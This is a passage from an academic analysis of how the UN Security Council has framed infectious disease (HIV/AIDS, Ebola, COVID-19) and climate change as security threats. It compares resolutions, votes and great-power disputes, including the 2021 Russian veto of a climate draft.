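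Gromyko made a cruder version of this argument in 1946, when he complained that an authority acting for all nations would answer to Washington. He had obvious reasons to say so, and his government was building its own bomb. But he was right that the American plan would have left only the United States with atomic weapons during the transition and given its allies a majority of the votes. A state can be sincere in calling something a threat to all of humanity and still benefit from the response it proposes, which is one reason rivals distrust such claims.

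Sears saw this problem himself. In a September 2020 conversation that Belfield recalls, he admitted that his work glossed over differences in trying to create "humanity", and asked who gets to define the word and for what ends. Hobson and Corry's warning applies most strongly to open-ended powers, and less to a narrow agreement whose members share control. The ozone treaty, for example, gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 it also had a fund to pay for their new equipment. Developing and industrial countries hold equal numbers of seats on the fund's governing committee, and neither group can outvote the other.

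## Infectious disease in the Security Council, 2000 to 2021

Infectious disease ought to be an easier subject for the great powers than the atomic bomb, because no government gains power by keeping a virus. The voting record seems to support this, since all fifteen members of the Security Council voted for each of the five main resolutions on disease adopted between 2000 and 2021. But only the 2014 resolution on Ebola in West Africa calls an outbreak a threat to international peace. The epidemic had killed more than 2,500 people by then. COVID-19 had killed about half a million by the time the members agreed on their first resolution about it, and they settled for weaker wording.

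The last column of the table uses the five-level scale. Level 2 is a collective statement, level 3 is a resolution naming a threat, and level 4 is collective measures.

| Resolution | Vote and sponsors | Wording about the threat | Main requests | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1308, HIV/AIDS, 17 July 2000 | Unanimous; United States | "may pose a risk to stability and security" | Training and voluntary testing for peacekeepers | Between 2 and 3 |
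| 2177, Ebola in West Africa, 18 September 2014 | Unanimous; United States, with at least 130 co-sponsors | "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | Medical aid, staff and open borders | 3 |
| 2439, Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 30 October 2018 | 15 to 0; all fifteen members | Names the situation in the country, and only a "recurring threat" from the virus | Safe access for health workers, an end to attacks | Between 2 and 3 |
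| 2532, COVID-19, 1 July 2020 | 15 to 0; France and Tunisia | "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" | A ceasefire and a 90-day humanitarian pause | Between 2 and 3 |
| 2565, COVID-19 vaccines, 26 February 2021 | 15 to 0; British draft with 112 co-sponsors | Same words as in 2020 | A pause for vaccination, sharing of doses | Between 2 and 3 |

### HIV/AIDS and the peacekeepers

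In January 2000 the United States used its rotating presidency of the Council to call a formal meeting on AIDS in Africa. Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador, then proposed a resolution, which Global Policy Forum (2000) described as making AIDS an international security issue for the first time. According to the summary by United Nations (2000), the British ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, argued at the July meeting that the epidemic created conditions in which political and ethnic tensions could worsen, and would therefore contribute to armed conflict.

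The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1308* (2000) is much more cautious than his speech. It deals with the threat in one conditional clause, about what the pandemic may do "if unchecked". Most of its practical paragraphs concern soldiers. The Council asked the Secretary-General to train peacekeepers in prevention. It also encouraged "interested" governments to "consider" strategies for educating, testing and treating their own personnel, but did not oblige them to do anything.

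The delegates of Namibia, Tunisia and Malaysia raised the price of treatment. Namibia's asked for affordable drugs for people who were dying without hope of treatment, though he conceded that AIDS did not fall directly under the Council. Peter Piot, who ran the UN's AIDS programme, put the cost of beating back the epidemic in Africa at $3 billion. In the resolution, the Council expresses only "keen interest" in further discussion of access to treatment. Thirteen of the fifteen members spoke that day. China and Russia did not, but both voted in favour, which is consistent with letting through a text that required nothing of them.

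Many writers nevertheless treat AIDS as the standard case of a securitised disease. In *HIV/AIDS and securitization theory* (2013), Colin McInnes and Simon Rushton doubt that it can be classed simply as a success or a failure, because acceptance of AIDS as a security threat varied between audiences. Their doubt is justified under the Copenhagen School's standard, because voluntary testing breaks no rules. However, the new training for peacekeepers might be enough to count as securitisation under Floyd's more lenient standard.

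The evidence for treating AIDS as a security threat was also weak. Tony Barnett and Gwyn Prins's *HIV/AIDS and security* (2006) found that writers were repeating alarming figures about infection in African armies that nobody could trace to a sound source. Most of the armies and states that people expected to collapse because of AIDS did not.

The large response to AIDS came from outside the Council. Ukraine's delegate had told the July meeting that the General Assembly should take the lead through a special session, and the Assembly held one in June 2001. Donors set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002, and in 2003 President George W. Bush proposed a $15 billion programme, presenting it to Congress as a work of mercy. Trade ministers came closer to an extraordinary measure than the Council did. They confirmed at Doha in November 2001 that a government could treat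 AIDS as a national emergency and license cheap copies of patented drugs.

### How the Council agreed on Ebola in 2014

The great powers were on poor terms in 2014. In March Russia vetoed a draft resolution on Crimea, and in May Russia and China vetoed a draft that would have referred Syria to the International Criminal Court. But in September both voted for an American-drafted resolution on Ebola.

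Ebola had been spreading in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone since the end of 2013. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 8 August 2014, and three weeks later the presidents of the three countries wrote to Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asking for a comprehensive response. The United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177* (2014) records the Council's meeting of 18 September, where members heard that cases were doubling every three weeks. David Nabarro, who coordinated the UN's work on Ebola, thought the response had to be twenty times larger. Jackson Niamah of Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, said by video from Monrovia that his centre was turning people away and that they were dying at its front door.

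The members determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak constituted a threat to international peace and security. Article 39 uses the verb "determine", but the members did not mention Chapter VII or use any of its powers. They encouraged, urged and called on governments to send staff and field hospitals, lift general travel bans and keep flights and shipping running. They "decided" only to keep the subject on their agenda.

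The affected governments had asked the UN for a response, which made it hard for any member to object that the Council was intruding on them. The case also resembled the Council's usual work. Liberia and Sierra Leone had come out of civil wars about a decade earlier, UN peacekeepers were still in Liberia, and the French ambassador called Ebola a threat to peace particularly because some of the affected countries were just emerging from conflict. The referent object was the stability of a few fragile states, a much narrower object than humanity and one much more familiar to the Council.

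In the UN's summary, the Russian and Chinese delegates described what their governments had contributed, such as a Russian epidemic team in Guinea and Chinese supplies and expertise, but did not argue that disease belongs before the Council. A state could vote for the Ebola resolution and claim credit for its aid without taking a position on that question. Samantha Power, the American ambassador, counted 130 co-sponsors at the meeting. Scrip's *Ebola*, a report in the pharmaceutical press, gives 134, and either figure was a record.

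### What the Ebola vote changed

At the meeting, Ban announced the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response, the UN's first mission for a health emergency. The United States sent nearly 3,000 troops, mostly to Liberia, to build treatment units and train staff. Britain concentrated on Sierra Leone and France on Guinea, while China and Cuba sent medical teams. The response as a whole therefore reached level 4.

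It is much harder to show that the resolution produced any of this. President Obama had announced the American deployment two days before the vote, and Ban told the members that he had already decided to set up the mission, which the General Assembly endorsed the next day. The vote therefore cannot have caused either decision. It may well have added pressure to contribute, because Ban was asking for almost $1 billion and many of the roughly 45 speakers announced new pledges.

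The appeal for open borders is a better test because it asked governments to do something many of them did not want to do. Australia, then an elected member of the Council, voted for the resolution, and its ambassador told the meeting that blanket travel restrictions were making it harder to fly in medical staff. Less than six weeks later, his government stopped issuing visas to people from the affected countries. Canada did much the same within days. Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare (2017), in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, found that 58 countries exceeded or disregarded the WHO's travel advice during the epidemic.

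Some of the aid saved lives. Adam Kucharski and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone*, estimated with a mathematical model that extra treatment beds prevented about 57,000 infections there by February 2015. In Liberia much of the help came late. The New York Times reported in April 2015 that nine of the eleven treatment units built by the American military had never treated an Ebola patient, because the epidemic had receded before they opened. By the time the WHO ended the emergency in March 2016, more than 11,300 people had died. The combined effort was eventually large enough for level 5, but the evidence for its effect concerns beds and nurses, and there is little to show what the Security Council's vote contributed.

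In December 2014 the Global Observatory said it was too early to judge the resolution's immediate impact, and saw the text mainly as evidence that the UN was increasingly securitising health. Later reviews concentrated on the mission. In July 2015 a panel led by Barbara Stocking, which the WHO had asked to assess the response, advised against creating a full UN mission of this kind for future health emergencies. The effect of the vote is hard to separate from that of the appeals, pledges and troop announcements of the same week, so the evidence does not establish that Resolution 2177 turned the epidemic round.

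### Ebola in a war zone, 2018

In August 2018 the government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in the east of the country, where armed groups were fighting and a large UN peacekeeping force was already deployed. The disease and the war directly made each other worse, since health workers could not trace contacts or vaccinate people where militias were attacking.

In October 2018 the Council took ten minutes to adopt a resolution on the outbreak. The UN Security Council's *8385th meeting* (2018) records that Ethiopia and Sweden had led the negotiations and that all fifteen members, including China, Russia and the United States, sponsored the text. The Council acted before the WHO, which had just decided that the outbreak was not yet an international emergency and did not declare one until July 2019.

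In *Resolution 2439* (2018), the UN Security Council recognised the virus as a recurring threat in the region but did not repeat the finding of 2014. It kept the formal phrase about international peace for the general situation in the country, as in an earlier resolution. The Council demanded safe access for medical staff, condemned attacks on them and welcomed the peacekeepers' help "within its existing mandate", so the force gained no new powers. It also noted that donors had left the humanitarian appeal severely short of money. The outbreak lasted until June 2020 and killed nearly 2,300 people.

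This securitisation caused little political difficulty. The Council had treated the Congolese war as its business for two decades, so members could respond to Ebola without settling whether a disease by itself is a matter for them. The Trump administration sponsored the resolution, which also placed the WHO in charge of the international response. Less than two years later, the same administration refused to accept a resolution that named the WHO.

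### COVID-19 and the dispute over the WHO

On 23 March 2020 Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a ceasefire in every war so that health workers could deal with the coronavirus. France and Tunisia drafted a resolution in support. According to NBC New York, diplomats said that all fifteen Council members agreed with the appeal and that it was the main point of the text, but the Council did not adopt the resolution until 100 days after the appeal.

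Negotiations on the Council's COVID-19 resolution stalled over whether to mention the WHO. Security Council Report's *Pandemics and Security* (2020) explains that the United States opposed any reference to the agency, while China insisted on one. President Trump suspended American funding for the WHO in April 2020, accusing it of mishandling the outbreak and deferring to Beijing. Praise for the agency would have implied that the early response had gone reasonably well, and his administration was telling American voters the opposite. China had reported the first cases and had good reason to want the praise.

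In early May the drafters replaced the name of the World Health Organization (WHO) with a phrase about the UN system, "including specialized health agencies". They put the text under a silence procedure, in which a draft counts as agreed unless a member objects before a deadline. The American mission seemed ready to accept it on the Thursday evening, according to a Guardian report in a digest by KFF, an American health policy organisation. On Friday 8 May the United States objected. CNN (2020) reported that it had rejected even the indirect phrase. A State Department official told the news agency AFP that China had repeatedly blocked compromises. At the end of the month Trump said the United States would leave the WHO.

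The two accounts are less contradictory than they look. Each government would accept a text that the other would not, and each could have ended the dispute by conceding a few words. The United States, however, made the final objection to the May compromise, and China could have agreed from the start to a text that did not name the agency.

Members adopted the resolution by written vote on 1 July. The text, in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 1 July 2020 from the President of the Security Council* (2020), does not mention the WHO or the "specialized health agencies" of the May draft, but it cites an April General Assembly resolution that recommends following WHO guidelines. The Council's text also omits the International Health Regulations, the treaty that requires governments to report outbreaks, which members had cited in both Ebola resolutions. It does not address where the virus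 came from, who should have given warning, or how countries should share tests and treatments.

The ceasefire remained in Resolution 2532. The Council demanded an immediate end to fighting in all situations on its agenda, called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days, and exempted operations against Islamic State, Al Qaeda and other groups it had listed as terrorist. The drafters kept the phrase "unprecedented extent" from the Ebola resolution but changed the verb, saying only that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace. The European Society of International Law's *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19* treats the resolution as a recommendation under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, and not as a binding decision under Chapter VII.

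The delay probably destroyed most of the resolution's value. Some governments and armed groups had responded to Guterres's appeal in March and April, but Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars, says they had lost interest by July and calls the resolution "a dead letter" on arrival. The following February, the Council itself noted that the world had not fully heeded its call.

That second resolution took two weeks to negotiate. President Biden had reversed the US withdrawal from the WHO on his first day in office, and Britain led the drafting. Lederer (2021) counted 112 co-sponsors, and the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 26 February 2021 from the President of the Security Council* (2021) lists China, Russia and the United States among them. The resolution praises the WHO by name for its "key leadership role". It demands a pause in fighting to let vaccination teams through, invites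 richer countries to donate doses and asks governments to avoid undue stockpiling.

The drafters weakened the reporting requirement. Security Council Report (2021) notes that the first version would have required a report every 90 days, whereas the final one asks for reports "frequently and as necessary". No government had to hand over any vaccine. COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022.

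### Ebola and COVID-19 compared

Ebola and COVID-19 seem comparable, since both crossed borders and overwhelmed hospitals, and in both cases health officials asked governments for urgent help. The Council adopted a resolution on Ebola six weeks after the WHO declared an emergency, but took five months to do so for COVID-19. Relations between Washington and Beijing had worsened sharply between the two outbreaks, which fits Sears's view that framing an issue as a threat to humanity fails when the great powers see each other as the greater danger.

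General hostility between the great powers is still a poor explanation for the Council's disagreement in 2020. Russia and the United States were in open conflict over Ukraine in 2014, yet they agreed on Ebola. In February 2021 the rivalry between China and the United States was as serious as it had been the previous summer, and the tariffs were still in place, but both countries sponsored the vaccine resolution. The United States had changed its position on the WHO, which removed the dispute over the one clause that had stalled the 2020 text.

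The outbreaks also differed in ways that had nothing to do with great-power relations. In September 2014 Ebola was spreading in three small countries, and none of the permanent members had an epidemic at home, so they could act as donors. By the summer of 2020 all five had lost thousands of people to Covid-19, and the American government had to explain to voters why the United States had recorded more deaths than any other country. Many leaders took the threat more seriously at home once it had reached them, and imposed lockdowns and emergency laws. In the Council, however, the shared experience made agreement harder, because governments now had to defend their own handling of the disease.

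Blame was probably the most important difference between Ebola and Covid-19. In 2014 Sierra Leone's foreign minister could tell the Council that Ebola was not of his country's making, and no powerful state had an interest in disputing it. In 2020 the United States was accusing China, another permanent member, of concealing the outbreak. The quarrel also reached the General Assembly. Health Policy Watch reported that only the United States and Israel voted against the Assembly's broad resolution on the pandemic that September. The text credited the WHO's leadership, and the American delegate repeated the charge of concealment. The majority could outvote Washington in the Assembly, but the American veto meant that the other fourteen members of the Council had to wait.

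How much governments had to give up explains less. Resolution 2177 called on them to provide money and staff and to keep borders open. Resolution 2532 called on warring parties to stop fighting, and required little of the permanent members beyond what their existing exemptions allowed. If governments agree whenever they have little to give up, which seemed a plausible reading of the Cold War cases, the ceasefire resolution should have passed within days. The two governments were protecting their accounts of who was at fault, rather than weapons or factories.

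Comparing 2014 with 2020 cannot separate these explanations, because all the relevant conditions changed at once. Comparing 2020 with 2021 is more useful. The disease was the same, it was still killing people in all five permanent members, and their rivalry continued, but the dispute over the WHO had ended and the talks were short. The comparison is still imperfect because vaccines were available by 2021 and China and Russia were both exporting them, so a resolution praising dose-sharing suited them.

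The language did not get stronger after the quarrel ended either. The members repeated "likely to endanger" in 2021, when they might have been able to agree on a threat determination. Perhaps the drafters copied words that everyone had already accepted, as diplomats often do. Or permanent members may be more willing to declare a threat in Liberia than one that includes their own territory.

### Whether security language is good for health

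The usual criticism is that security language directs help to the wrong people. In *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?*, Stefan Elbe (2006) warned that it could shift the response from civil society to armies and intelligence services, which have the power to override patients' rights. He also warned that it could encourage governments to treat soldiers and elites first, and add to the stigma people with HIV already faced. Resolution 1308 gives some support to the worry about putting soldiers first, since nearly all its measures were for military personnel.

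Simon Rushton (2011) made a related objection in *Global Health Security*, arguing that international policy puts the security of rich countries first by concentrating on containing diseases that might travel to them. Malaria kills several hundred thousand people a year, most of them young African children, but the Security Council has never passed a resolution on it like the one on Ebola. Emergencies can also take staff away from ordinary care. Alyssa Parpia and colleagues (2016), in *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, estimated that if the Ebola epidemic halved access to treatment in the three countries, it caused more than 10,000 additional deaths from malaria, AIDS and tuberculosis, nearly as many as Ebola itself killed. This figure does not measure the harm from security language, because fear of clinics and the deaths of doctors would have kept patients away however the Council described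 the outbreak.

The evidence on money is mixed. In *Has donor prioritization of HIV/AIDS displaced aid for other health issues?*, Jeremy Shiffman (2008) examined health aid from 1992 to 2005. The share going to AIDS grew rapidly while funding for family planning and related programmes stagnated, and he concluded that some displacement was likely. But total health aid quadrupled over the same period, which probably softened the effect. Supporters of security language can reply that ministers who ignore appeals to compassion sometimes respond to appeals to stability. Elbe accepted that such language could bring in attention and resources, but left whether to use it as an unresolved dilemma.

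Council members used security language in the Ebola resolution to urge governments to lift travel bans and send help, which is also evidence against critics who expect such language to lead to closed borders and quarantine. Liberia had sent soldiers to seal off a poor district of Monrovia in August 2014, before the Council acted, and a teenage boy died after troops fired on residents. So coercion can happen without a resolution, and declaring an outbreak a threat to international peace and security can support a more open policy, though Australia's visa ban shows that such a declaration does little to constrain governments.

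Joanne Liu, who led Médecins Sans Frontières, argued both sides of this question. In September 2014 she asked governments to send military units trained for biological disasters, on condition that nobody used them for quarantine or crowd control. In March 2019, after returning from the Congolese outbreak, she said that using police to force people to comply with health measures was unethical and counterproductive. Patients there were avoiding the treatment centres, and some of their neighbours had come to see the responders as the enemy.

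## Climate change in the Security Council since 2007

In February 2021 all fifteen members of the Security Council voted for a resolution on COVID-19 vaccines. In December, when the Council had the same members, Russia vetoed a draft resolution on climate change. Some objectors had said that other bodies already dealt with the climate. Niger's ambassador, whose government had helped to draft the text, asked why, in that case, the Council had adopted resolutions on the coronavirus when the WHO existed and was more than capable. His question is a good test of the reasons governments gave for opposing the climate text.

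The vetoed draft was the first resolution on climate change in general, rather than on a single country or conflict, to reach a vote. Governments had been raising the subject in the Council for fourteen years by then. The table lists the main attempts and the level each reached on the five-level scale, where level 1 is a formal debate, level 2 a collective statement and level 3 a resolution naming a threat.

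| Date | Attempt | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2007 | First Council debate, called by Britain | No agreed text | 1 |
| June 2009 | General Assembly resolution 63/281 | Adopted by consensus | 2, outside the Council |
| 20 July 2011 | Presidential statement, under Germany | Agreed by all fifteen members | 2 |
| February 2013 | Informal Arria-formula meeting, held by Britain and Pakistan | No decision possible | Below 1 |
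| 31 March 2017 | Resolution 2349 on the Lake Chad Basin | Unanimous; one paragraph on climate | Between 2 and 3, for one region |
| 25 January 2019 | Council debate, called by the Dominican Republic | No agreed text | 1 |
| July 2020 | German draft of a thematic resolution | Dropped after an American objection; a debate went ahead | 1 |
| 13 December 2021 | Irish and Nigerien draft of a thematic resolution | Russian veto | 1; the text itself would have ranked between 2 and 3 |

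### The first debate and the statement of 2011

Forty governments from outside the Council asked to speak at the 2007 debate. Small island states made the strongest securitising moves. Barbados called climate change a global emergency, as Lucile Maertens (2021) records in *Climatizing the UN Security Council*, and Tuvalu's delegate described a chemical war whose weapons were chimney stacks and exhaust pipes. Neither country had a vote, and both were asking the governments of the largest economies to treat their own emissions as a security threat.

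Developing countries were divided from the first day over whether the Council was the right forum. Pakistan, speaking for the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing states, complained that the Council was encroaching on bodies in which every country has a seat. China argued that the Council lacked the expertise. Namibia disagreed with both. Its delegate expected his people to grow more vulnerable while one Kyoto agreement after another came and went, and he wanted an effective mechanism put in charge.

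The island states then went to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In June 2009 the Assembly expressed deep concern that climate change could have security implications and asked the Secretary-General for a report. In his report that September, he wrote that people often saw climate change as making existing threats worse. This description of climate change as an aggravating factor, not a threat in itself, has shaped almost every later text.

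Germany brought the subject back to the Council in July 2011. Russia resisted a presidential statement for so long that the American ambassador, Susan Rice, publicly called the delay pathetic. The members finally agreed on a statement voicing concern that the possible harm from a changing climate might, over time, worsen "certain existing threats" to peace, according to extracts collected by Security Council Report. The wording was heavily qualified, but Russia, China and India, then an elected member, all accepted it. The members have never agreed on another text about climate and security in general.

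### Lake Chad, and the American objection of 2020

After 2011 supporters relied heavily on informal meetings, which opponents could not prevent, and these kept climate change under discussion. Britain held the first in February 2013 with Pakistan, which had spoken for the objectors in 2007. According to the website Climate Diplomacy, the meeting was about the security dimensions of climate change. The Secretary-General, a World Bank vice-president and a campaigner from Climate Action Network spoke. Maertens counts five such meetings devoted entirely to climate between 2013 and 2020.

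The Council made more progress when it dealt with a particular place. Its March 2017 resolution on the Lake Chad Basin mainly concerned the armed group Boko Haram, but one paragraph recognised that climate and ecological change, among other factors, affected the region's stability, and called for proper assessment of the risks. China, Russia and the United States all voted for the resolution, although Donald Trump had been president for two months. As with Ebola in West Africa, the referent object was the stability of a few fragile states that were already on the Council's agenda.

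The Council's members could not reach such an agreement on climate change in general. Sixty governments from outside the Council joined the January 2019 debate, compared with forty in 2007, but the members could not agree even on a statement. India's delegate warned that treating climate change as a security matter would set states against each other, encourage military solutions and bring "the wrong actors to the table". Wæver had collected much the same arguments against "environmental security" in 1995. Indonesia's delegate then suggested training peacekeepers for "climate peace missions", which was close to what India's delegate had warned against.

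Germany had joined the Council that month and hoped to bring climate risks into all of its resolutions. It prepared a thematic draft for its presidency in July 2020. According to Security Council Report (2022), Germany dropped the draft after the United States said it would block any thematic outcome. The draft seems to have had enough support from the rest of the Council, since ten members issued a joint statement on climate and security that year, one more than the nine votes a resolution needs. Hardt (2021) examines the statement in *The United Nations Security Council at the Forefront of (Climate) Change*.

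### What the 2021 draft would have done

Joe Biden's administration reversed the American position in 2021, and Ireland and Niger began work on a new draft. It eventually had 113 co-sponsors, including the United States and Britain. Crisis Group's *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021) notes that Council members France, Kenya and Viet Nam supported the draft without co-sponsoring it.

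The UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2021) made modest requests. It asked the Secretary-General to make climate-related risk "a central component" of UN conflict-prevention strategies, and to report within two years on how climate change affected the places already on the Council's agenda. It encouraged peacekeeping missions to consider the subject "within their existing mandates", and asked for staff training "within existing resources". It also welcomed the posting of climate specialists to the UN mission in Somalia and encouraged similar posts elsewhere.

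The draft's strongest claim, in the preamble, is that the effects of climate change could lead to conflict and pose "a key risk to global peace, security, and stability". This is not a threat determination. The sponsors did not invoke Chapter VII, the source of the Council's binding powers, and the members would have "decided" only to remain seized of the matter. Sanctions would have needed a second resolution, which any permanent member could have vetoed. Nothing in the draft supports the claim, made in a commentary published by Columbia University's school of international affairs, that a resolution like this one opens the door to economic sanctions over harmful climate practices.

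The draft also set no limits on carbon emissions. Its sponsors described the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement as the primary forums for negotiating the global response. Krampe and de Coning, researchers at peace and foreign policy institutes in Stockholm and Oslo, thought the draft's main purpose was symbolic. They are probably right, since the Secretary-General could have done most of what it requested without it. But it would also have given officials a standing instruction to cite whenever a government asked why they were working on climate change.

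### The objections of Russia, India and China

On 13 December, twelve members voted for the draft, Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. Only Russia's vote blocked the draft, because India is not a permanent member and has no veto. If Russia had abstained, the resolution would have passed by twelve votes to one.

In the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021), the Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, explained his government's objection to a "generic, automatic connection" between climate change and international security. He said it would distract the Council from the real causes of wars, which he said included Western military action and the legacy of colonial rule. He also said that peacekeepers could not judge how the climate affected a conflict after only a short course. Above all, he called the approach "a ticking time bomb", because the whole world feels the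 effects of climate change and anyone could use them as a pretext to put an unwelcome country on the Council's agenda.

India's ambassador, T. S. Tirumurti, spoke mostly about who would make decisions on climate change. Every country takes part in the UN climate convention, and decisions there need consensus. In the Council, he said, a few states could decide as they liked, and many of its members were the main historical contributors to climate change. He accused developed countries of trying to hide their lack of progress on promises made under the convention, and demanded $1 trillion in climate finance. He accepted that climate change may have made conflicts in the Sahel worse, but thought it misleading to view those conflicts mainly in terms of climate.

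China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, also accepted that climate change could affect peace, but said that how it did so was "far from clear". In the English record he warned against the "securitization of climate issues", using the theory's own term. He complained that by leaving out the principle that rich countries bear more responsibility, the sponsors would give those countries new excuses. Yet he also proposed that the Council use its "unique authority" to set up a mechanism to monitor whether developed countries kept their promises.

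That proposal is hard to reconcile with the view that climate policy does not belong in the Council. Zhang seems to have objected less to the forum than to a text that did not say which countries had obligations. All three governments were also willing to let the Council discuss climate in a particular region. The rival draft they submitted on the Sahel, which the Council never adopted, covered climate together with terrorism, poverty and weak local government.

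Kenya voted for the resolution but shared several of these complaints. Its ambassador, Martin Kimani, recalled that African countries had swallowed "a bitter pill" for the sake of consensus at the Glasgow climate conference a month earlier. He wondered why some of the governments that had weakened their commitments there were now the draft's strongest supporters. He wanted the Council to have the courage to deal with the major emitters too.

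### Does great-power division explain the failure?

Russia's vote alone was legally enough to stop the 2021 resolution on climate and security. Nebenzia's speeches were full of hostility to the West, and Russian troops were gathering near Ukraine at the time. But Russia had opposed the subject for years before that crisis, and had still voted for the climate paragraph on Lake Chad in 2017, three years after it annexed Crimea. Strategic rivalry may explain why Russia was willing to stand almost alone against 113 co-sponsors, but not why it objected in the first place.

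The rivalry between the United States and China explains even less. It was about as intense in July 2020 as in December 2021, but the United States went from threatening a veto to co-sponsorship. China might have been expected to oppose an American-backed text, but it abstained, which Crisis Group found striking. The American president had changed, which fits the part of Sears's theory about leaders' beliefs. This explanation avoids the usual charge of circular reasoning because both presidents had made their views on climate change plain before the decisions.

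Another explanation is that governments objected to the Council itself, where most countries have no vote. This was India's main argument, and developing states have long made it. Nebenzia used it when he presented the veto as protection for the 80 countries that had not co-sponsored the draft. Some of those countries, such as Kenya, did not oppose the draft, but the group also included Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and even Bangladesh, one of the countries most exposed to rising seas. However, many African, Caribbean and Pacific states did co-sponsor it, so the vote was not simply a dispute between rich and poor countries.

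Niger's question about the coronavirus challenges the argument from the Council's mandate. India, Russia and China had all voted for the vaccine resolution ten months earlier, without objecting that health belonged to the WHO. They may have treated climate differently because the WHO mostly advises governments, whereas the climate convention is where governments bargain over who cuts emissions and who pays. Because decisions there need consensus, a single large country can hold out for better terms. In Glasgow, India and China had secured a last-minute change from phasing "out" coal power to phasing it "down". India would have had no such leverage in the Council, where it had one of fifteen votes and its term would soon end.

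This makes responsibility for emissions a strong candidate for explaining the opposition. The four largest emitters in 2021 were China, the United States, India and Russia. China, India and Russia declined to support that year's draft, and the United States had stopped a similar one the year before. Since the text placed no limits on emissions, these governments must have been worried about what might follow from it. The pattern is suggestive, but four countries are too few to prove much, and the United States' support for the 2021 draft shows that a large emitter can back such a text if its leaders wish to.

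Fear of intervention is harder to assess, because governments had reason to exaggerate it. Russia could have vetoed any later sanctions or use of force but not an agenda item, so Nebenzia's warning about pretexts had some basis. But nine members could already put a country on the agenda for any reason, and the draft would not have changed that. The fear is more plausible for India and for smaller states, which would have to rely on another country's veto.

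The record suggests that large emitters did not want questions of responsibility to move to a body with different voting rules, and that Russia acted on this reluctance by using its veto. Great-power division was enough to stop the resolution. If the great powers had agreed, India and many other countries would still have objected, and the Council would have overruled them. That might have been a success under Sears's theory, but India's ambassador said he feared that outcome.

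### What researchers found in the debates

Most research on these debates analyses what the delegates said. Maertens examined the official records of the five Council debates held between 2007 and 2020, press releases, and material on the informal meetings to explain why governments kept bringing the subject back after so many failures. She attributes this to "climatisation", a process in which governments and experts come to treat other fields of politics as climate matters. In the Council, she argues, climate change became unavoidable for members. They came under pressure to accept responsibility for it, experts and vulnerable states gained a bigger role, and delegates proposed remedies from climate policy, such as better data and early warning.

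She also found that countries had something to gain from the campaign. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which has about 110,000 people, credited its views on climate change for its election to the Council. Estonia, Ireland, Kenya and Norway all used the subject in their bids for seats. This helps to explain why elected members led most of the attempts. Her study is qualitative, with excerpts chosen to illustrate each type of argument, so it can show that an argument occurred but not how common it was.

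She found that while parliaments and cities were increasingly declaring a climate emergency, delegates seldom used the word in the Council's official debates, apart from those of a few island states. They usually spoke of risks, assessments and prevention. In doing so they were not asking for extraordinary measures, so Copenhagen School scholars would hesitate to call their statements securitising moves. Maertens and Trombetta (2023), in *Climate change at the United Nations Security Council*, similarly concluded that over the whole period to December 2021 the debates had not led to exceptional measures, though climate change had entered several parts of the Council's work.

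Scartozzi (2022), in *Climate Change in the UN Security Council*, examined about 83,000 documents that the Council published between 2001 and 2021. He looked for securitisation, climatisation and "riskification", in which speakers present the climate as a condition to manage and not as an enemy to defeat. According to *Climate Change in the United Nations Security Council*, a summary of his talk at the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI), he found general agreement that the subject could fall within the Council's remit, and all the members accepted that climate change may make security risks worse. Scartozzi (2021), in *The UN Security Council at a Turning Point*, had earlier attributed the stalemate to disagreements over concepts and procedure.

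If this is right, the audience accepted much of the claim about danger but rejected the proposed response. The speeches of December 2021 support this view, since India and China both conceded a link between climate and conflict but did not vote for the draft resolution. Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue that officials make global threats manageable by treating them as permanent conditions. The draft's requests for reports and training may support their argument, but its opponents resisted even those.

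A state can accept that climate change is dangerous without accepting that it is a security issue. This distinction helps explain China's position, one of the cases in Juha Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization*. In one Council speech, Zhang praised the Paris Agreement, called for net-zero emissions and asked other members not to securitise the issue. A study that only counted references to climate change would probably misclassify him as a supporter of securitisation.

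Columbia SIPA's commentary reports research showing that, in their speeches, the permanent members stressed the security side of climate change more than the countries in danger did. It suggests this is because the permanent members would gain power if the Council's remit grew. That may hold for Britain and France, but China and Russia would gain the same power and still opposed the draft. An average across the five permanent members therefore hides the disagreement that decided the vote.

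### Climate work without a thematic resolution

Climate change remained in the Council's decisions after the veto. By 2021 the members had already mentioned its effects in texts on Somalia, Darfur, South Sudan, Mali, Iraq, Cyprus and several other places. These references are usually a paragraph or two in a long resolution about a peacekeeping mission, asking the mission or the Secretary-General to take climate risks into account. Kyed and Chambers (2026), in *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council*, count eleven missions whose work reflects climate change, although the Council has never given the subject a formal thematic mandate.

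Such paragraphs have survived because they are negotiated as part of a mission that most members want to keep, so a permanent member that dislikes the climate wording has to decide whether opposing it is worth holding up the peacekeepers. They also answer the objection that China and Russia made in 2021, since they concern particular conflicts. Where a mission employs a climate specialist, the response arguably reaches level 4, collective measures, though in a limited form. These measures help peacekeepers cope with drought or floods but do not slow warming, so they cannot bring the response to level 5.

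A separate body, the Climate Security Mechanism, works inside the UN's administration. The UN's political department, development programme and environment programme set it up in 2018, with money from Sweden, Norway, Germany and Britain, to supply the Council and other UN bodies with assessments of climate risk. No Council resolution created it, so no member could veto it. It depends on donors and on officials' willingness to use its work. Also in 2018, Germany and Nauru founded a Group of Friends on Climate and Security with 27 member states. The Climate Security Mechanism (2026) reports that the group now has more than 80.

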